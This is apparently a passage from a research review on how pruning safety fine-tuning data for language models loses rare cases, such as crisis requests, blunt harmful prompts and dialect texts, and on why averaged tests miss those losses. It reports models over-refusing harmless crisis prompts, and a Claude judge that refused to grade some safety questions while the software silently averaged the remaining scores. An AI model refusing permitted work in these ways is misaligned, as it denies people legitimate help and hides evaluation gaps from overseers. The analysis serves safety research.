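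Dharmasiri and colleagues tested ten datasets, two of them text, and assumed that the selector could not see the hidden groups. Difficulty scores often partly indicated which examples belonged to the unusual combinations. Scores based on embeddings gave almost no indication on the more realistic datasets, including one of online comments, so selecting by them was less likely to remove those examples systematically. Even when selecting difficult examples made the subset more balanced, it did not reliably improve accuracy on the worst-performing group. For safety data, this suggests that a subset could meet its quota of self-harm examples and still lack, for example, indirect requests in teenage slang.

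Language models should be less vulnerable than image classifiers to losing rare examples. An image classifier needs a separate label for each class and can't learn one it never sees. A safety-trained model gives much the same answer to many kinds of harmful request, so learning to refuse requests about fraud may also help it refuse requests about poisoning. It also has broad knowledge from pretraining. Sorscher and colleagues found that pretraining made heavy pruning safer for image models too. A model pretrained on a much larger dataset did at least as well after fine-tuning on 10% of CIFAR-10 as after fine-tuning on all of it.

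The rare cases most at risk are therefore probably those where the usual refusal is wrong. A person in crisis may need a supportive reply, and a nurse asking about lethal doses may need the facts. If pruning removes the few examples of these cases, the remaining refusals will not teach the model how to respond to them.

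## What pruned safety data loses, and what tests miss

There is much less evidence about lost categories for language models than for image classifiers, because safety researchers usually report one average per test. Three results suggest specific losses: AlpaGasus's subset was missing coding examples, some disguised attacks still succeeded after training on Cliff-as-a-judge's subset, and training on SDPO's easy pairs led to over-refusal. The clearest case comes from a selection rule that Li and colleagues tried and rejected while building LIS.

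### Long prompts crowd out plain ones

When Li and colleagues compared selectors on 1,200 examples, they also tried LIS's rule without dividing by prompt length, so that it always added the prompt with the most new features. The table shows the share of unsafe answers after training on that subset and on a random one.

| Test | Random | Most new features |
|---|---|---|
| HarmEval (plain requests) | 1.73% | 5.82% |
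| S-Eval, simple | 8.02% | 9.25% |
| SALAD-Bench, simple | 3.49% | 4.41% |
| S-Eval, disguised | 24.34% | 16.91% |
| SALAD-Bench, disguised | 19.68% | 11.78% |
| Jailbreak-Distillation | 21.29% | 17.42% |
| Average | 13.1% | 10.9% |

The model became better at resisting disguised attacks but worse at refusing direct harmful requests. Li and colleagues attribute this to prompt length. Disguised attacks tend to be long because they wrap the request in role-play or background, so the rule fills the subset with them, leaving less room for short, direct requests. Dividing by length brought HarmEval down to 0.55%, which supports this explanation. Counting the disguised prompts in each subset would be an easy way to check it.

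HarmEval has about 550 questions, according to *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), so the two rates correspond to about 10 and 32 unsafe answers. That gap is too large to be noise in the test, and results on the other two tests of plain requests differed in the same direction. But each subset has only one result, so some of the gap could come from the training run.

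The average alone would make this rule look like an improvement, even though the rate of unsafe answers on HarmEval more than tripled. That was a rise of 4 points, which was outweighed by drops of 7 or 8 points on two tests of disguised attacks, where unsafe answers were common to begin with. The selector rewarded variety and left too few blunt requests, which are probably the most ordinary kind of harmful prompt.

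### Crisis requests in a Portuguese model

Menezes and colleagues found another kind of gap while training Manacá, their Brazilian Portuguese model. The third version refused 8 of 34 harmless test prompts, including some from people asking how to help a friend in crisis. For the fourth version, they repeated their best crisis examples in the training set. That version refused 4 of the 34 harmless prompts and 15 of 16 harmful ones, up from 14.

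A plausible explanation is that the training set had 1,539 refusals, some of them probably about self-harm, and too few examples of how to answer someone who mentions a crisis for a good reason. But Menezes and colleagues also raised the total number of helpful examples from 145 to 280, so the crisis examples may not explain all of the improvement. They trained each version only once, and a difference of four prompts out of 34 could be chance. A later test with 184 harmless prompts compared the fourth version with other developers' models, not with the third version.

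The third version lacked crisis examples because the developers had included too few, not because anyone had pruned them. The case still suggests what could happen if a selector treated the repeated crisis examples in the fourth version's data as redundant and removed them.

### Filtered data in many languages

In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) removed a much larger share of their data than most filtering studies do. They fine-tuned models on only the 20% of examples that each filter rated least risky, from two pools covering up to 65 languages. Their own filter, MMSAFE, extends LARF, which scores examples at a single layer of the model.

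One layer may not suit every language. In MMSAFE's version of LARF's layer test, run on Llama 3.1 in 18 languages, layer 8 mattered in many of them, but layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. MMSAFE therefore adds the LARF-style score at a shared layer to the average score at a few layers specific to the example's language. Examples in languages outside those 18 get only the shared-layer score, so the languages with the least data may also get the crudest filter.

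The table shows how many harmful answers Llama 3 gave after training on data from Nemotron, one of the pools, as a percentage of the number it gave after training on a random 20% of that pool. All three tests are multilingual.

| Filter | LinguaSafe | XSafety | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 192.5% | 248.7% | 40.8% |
| He's gradient filter | 148.3% | 71.4% | 55.3% |
| LARF | 26.6% | 6.6% | 9.9% |
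| MMSAFE | 20.1% | 3.5% | 10.5% |

SEAL's selection led to two and a half times as many harmful answers as random choice on XSafety and fewer than half as many on MultiJail. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that SEAL was either much worse or much better than random choice. Averaged over both pools and all three tests, SEAL scored 106%, which makes it look about the same as random choice.

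The Nemotron pool consists of examples labelled safe in a multilingual safety dataset, so it probably contains refusals. A filter that removed most of those refusals could easily do worse than random choice. The main results combine all languages, so they don't show whether the damage was concentrated in particular languages.

Different tests can lead to opposite conclusions about safety even when nobody filters the data. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on school maths problems gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on one test, SORRY-Bench, but more often on part of BeaverTails. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that how much harmless fine-tuning changes safety depends on the language of the training data, and recommends testing in several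 languages. A developer who prunes a multilingual set and then tests only in English therefore learns little about safety in the other languages.

### Toxicity filters and dialect

The best-documented losses come from an earlier stage of training, when developers filter the web text a model first learns from. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of web pages whose makers dropped every page containing a word from a blocklist. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

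Two other papers from that year found the effect in trained models. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that methods for making a model less toxic also made it worse at predicting text in African American English and text with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The harm to White-aligned English was smaller. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) confirmed the dialect gap, but its human raters also found that filtering the training data made the model's output less toxic, particularly after prompts in African American English. A toxicity score alone would have shown this benefit but not the damage to the model's ability to predict the dialect.

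Newer filters have not fixed this. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in mainstream English, and 13 of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. Texts in the dialect made up 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered collection and 0.0009% in one of the most strictly filtered. These shares are rough because Deas and colleagues identified the dialect with a classifier, and native speakers who checked a sample of the texts it picked out saw features of the dialect in fewer than half.

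Safety classifiers have similar biases, which matters because researchers use them both to select examples and to grade answers. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited three such classifiers on web sentences that at least one older filter had flagged.

| Classifier | Flagged, transgender mentions | Flagged, cisgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 38.1% | 21.5% |
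| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% |

Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a classifier flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary text could be quite different. These classifiers are also built for prompts and answers, not isolated sentences from web pages. Still, using one to drop every example with an "unsafe" answer could remove good answers to harmless questions about being transgender, which teach a model not to refuse such questions.

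### How few examples are enough?

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, come closest to measuring what happens when a rare group shrinks. They trained a small classifier to separate toxic from harmless prompts for an image generator. They kept the training set at roughly 4,150 prompts and varied the share written in five non-standard English dialects. They measured accuracy for each of the 12 combinations of language variety and label, and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

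| Dialect share | Dialect prompts (approx.) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 95.0% | 68.2% ± 17.3 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 97.7% | 84.6% ± 19.7 |
| 1% | 40 | 99.95% | 99.5% ± 1.0 |
| 2.5% | 100 | 99.9% | 99.1% ± 1.5 |

With no dialect examples, average accuracy was 95%, but accuracy on the worst group was 68%. Nearly all the extra errors were false alarms on harmless dialect prompts. About 40 examples, or eight per dialect, removed the problem. With about 20, results varied widely with the random seed.

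This is encouraging for anyone who can protect a few dozen examples, but it also suggests that pruning without checking what gets removed is risky. The classifier's task was easy, though. The toxic prompts came from a collection of risky prompts and the harmless ones from photo captions, so the two sets probably differed in many ways besides toxicity. A language model translated the prompts into dialect, and no native speakers checked the translations. A chat model learning when to refuse might need more examples, or it might need fewer because its pretraining data already included a lot of dialect.

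The experiment also can't separate the effect of the share of dialect examples from the effect of their number, because Kim and colleagues kept the total fixed and both rose together. Random pruning lowers the number but keeps the share about the same. If a set of 4,150 examples with 40 dialect examples were randomly cut to 415, about four dialect examples would remain, still about 1%. The experiment doesn't show whether those four would work as well as the original 40, which a developer with a small budget would want to know.

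### Would a missing harm matter?

No published study appears to have pruned a set of safety examples and then tested rare harms separately. Kumar and colleagues reported results by type of harm, but they compared two training methods rather than a subset with the full set it came from.

Research on models' internal workings gives reasons to expect either result. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models use the same mechanism to generate different types of harmful response. If refusal training acts on that mechanism, training a model to refuse requests about fraud and violence might also teach it to refuse requests about poisoning, even after the poisoning examples are pruned.

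To isolate what distinguishes one category of harm from another, *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) took the direction in a model's internal state that marks a category as harmful and subtracted the part it shares with harm in general. The remainder could still mark requests as harmful and make the model refuse, although its effect on refusal varied more among the three models tested. A model could therefore handle most harms through the general signal and still need examples for a category where that signal is weak. Neither paper trained models on pruned data, so this remains an open question.

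### Why ordinary tests miss such losses

The main problem is that an average can hide a failure in one category. Suppose a test has 14 categories with 50 prompts each, and a model trained on the full pool answers 10% of the prompts in every category unsafely. A model trained on a selected subset lowers that rate to 5% in 13 categories but raises it to 50% in the last. The overall rate falls from 10% to about 8.2%, so the pruned set looks better. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, call this hidden stratification, a term from medical imaging, where a system can be accurate overall and still keep missing a rare, aggressive cancer. The remedy they describe is to report results for each slice of the test, which public leaderboards rarely do.

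Reporting results by category helps only if the test has the right categories. HarmEval takes its 11 categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, so it has no prompts for a harm that neither company lists. Pham and colleagues filled their quotas using harm categories from BeaverTails, and their main harm test was 700 BeaverTails prompts spread over the same 14 categories. If pruning removed the examples that fit none of those categories, no quota would prevent it and no prompt in that test would reveal it. Their other test, SALAD-Bench, has its own categories, but they report its results as a single rate.

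Researchers can also use the same classifier to select examples and to test the model. Li and colleagues included an over-refusal prompt in LIS only if Qwen3Guard flagged it, and they used Qwen3Guard again to grade the safety answers when deciding how many examples of each kind to include. If Qwen3Guard fails to recognize harm in some subject, harmless prompts about that subject are unlikely to enter the set, and unsafe answers about it will pass the check. The main tests used other classifiers, which limits the problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a small set may not cover some extreme scenarios.

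A judge may even refuse to grade an answer. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score answers on a general Portuguese test and found that it refused to score two of the six safety questions, regardless of the answer. The software averaged the other four scores and gave no warning. The same thing had happened in all eight of the project's earlier reports that used this test. Judges are most likely to refuse the most sensitive prompts, so a test could miss a rare and severe harm.

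Finally, most categories have too few prompts. If a model fails on a share $p$ of all requests of some kind, the chance that it passes $n$ independent test prompts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model has no failures in 20 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$, so it could still fail on up to about 14% of such requests.

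| Prompts, no failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

HarmEval and the BeaverTails test have about 50 prompts per category. XSafety has 200 for each of 14 safety issues, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026). Its ten language versions contain the same 2,800 prompts in translation, so they can show that a model is less safe in a particular language but can't reveal a new kind of harm.

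Small categories cause false alarms too. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% in each of 14 categories, and a developer tests each category with 20 prompts. On average, five categories will show no failures. There is also about a two-in-three chance that at least one category will show three or more failures, a rate of 15% or higher. A developer checking for damage from pruning would therefore probably find a category that looks damaged, even if pruning had no effect.

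### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to plant known rare cases in a safety pool, prune the pool, and check how the trained models behave.

1. **Choose two rare cases.** One should be a harm that the starting model doesn't already refuse. The other should be a kind of request where the usual refusal is wrong, such as asking how to help a friend in crisis. A pilot should compare training with none of these examples and with 200. If the results are the same, other examples already cover the case, and there is nothing for pruning to lose.
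2. **Build the pools.** Each has 10,000 examples, including 0, 10, 50 or 200 of each rare case, with common examples making up the difference. Several people should write the rare examples, so that they aren't near-copies, and different people should write the test prompts.
3. **Prune.** Seven selectors each keep 500 and 2,000 examples without seeing the planted labels: random choice, a judge's quality score, a difficulty score, feature coverage with and without length correction, influence scores, and quotas based on categories assigned by a language model.
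4. **Count the survivors.** This needs no training, so the experimenter can repeat it on many pools to learn how often each selector drops a rare case entirely.
5. **Train.** Every combination gets at least ten runs with different seeds, with a new draw each time for random choice. Models trained on the full pools provide the comparison.
6. **Repair.** Where a selector kept too few rare examples, the experimenter swaps some back in for common ones, keeping the subset the same size, and trains again. If the failures disappear, the missing examples caused them. If they don't, something else about the subset did, such as the length of its prompts.

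The sizes are chosen to separate the effect of the rare examples' share from the effect of their number, which Kim and colleagues could not do. Randomly pruning a pool with 50 rare examples down to 2,000 examples leaves about ten rare ones, or 0.5% of the subset. Randomly pruning a pool with 200 rare examples down to 500 examples also leaves about ten, but they make up 2% of the subset.

Testing each rare case with 500 prompts would be enough to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 10% one, since an 80% chance of detecting that difference takes about 435 prompts per model. Each case also needs 500 similar-looking prompts that call for the opposite response. Otherwise, a model could pass by refusing everything or by answering everything. At least two judges should grade the answers, people should check a sample, and the results should include how often a judge refused to grade. *Lost in Refusal*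 (2026) suggests running the safety classifier on fine-tuned models' answers to harmless prompts as another control. If the classifier flags more of those answers after fine-tuning, it may be reacting to a change of style.

More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, worst-group accuracy varied between seeds by 17 to 20 points when dialect examples were scarce. With ten runs, that leaves a standard error of about 6 points, so ten runs would detect a collapse in accuracy but not a modest decline. The experimenter should also report how many runs failed badly, because a developer who trains only one model could get one of those failures even if the average is good.

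The training would be affordable. At the speed Li and colleagues reported for an 8-billion-parameter model, all the runs, including repairs, would take about 700 GPU-hours, which is less than four days on a machine with eight GPUs. Grading would probably cost more, because about 1,000 models would each answer 2,000 prompts.

A developer who doesn't have the resources for any of this can still carry out the fourth step on a real pool by labelling the examples of a few rare cases that matter for the product, running the selector and counting how many of those examples are left. The developer can't tell from the count how the model will behave, but a count of zero is a good reason to put some examples back before training.
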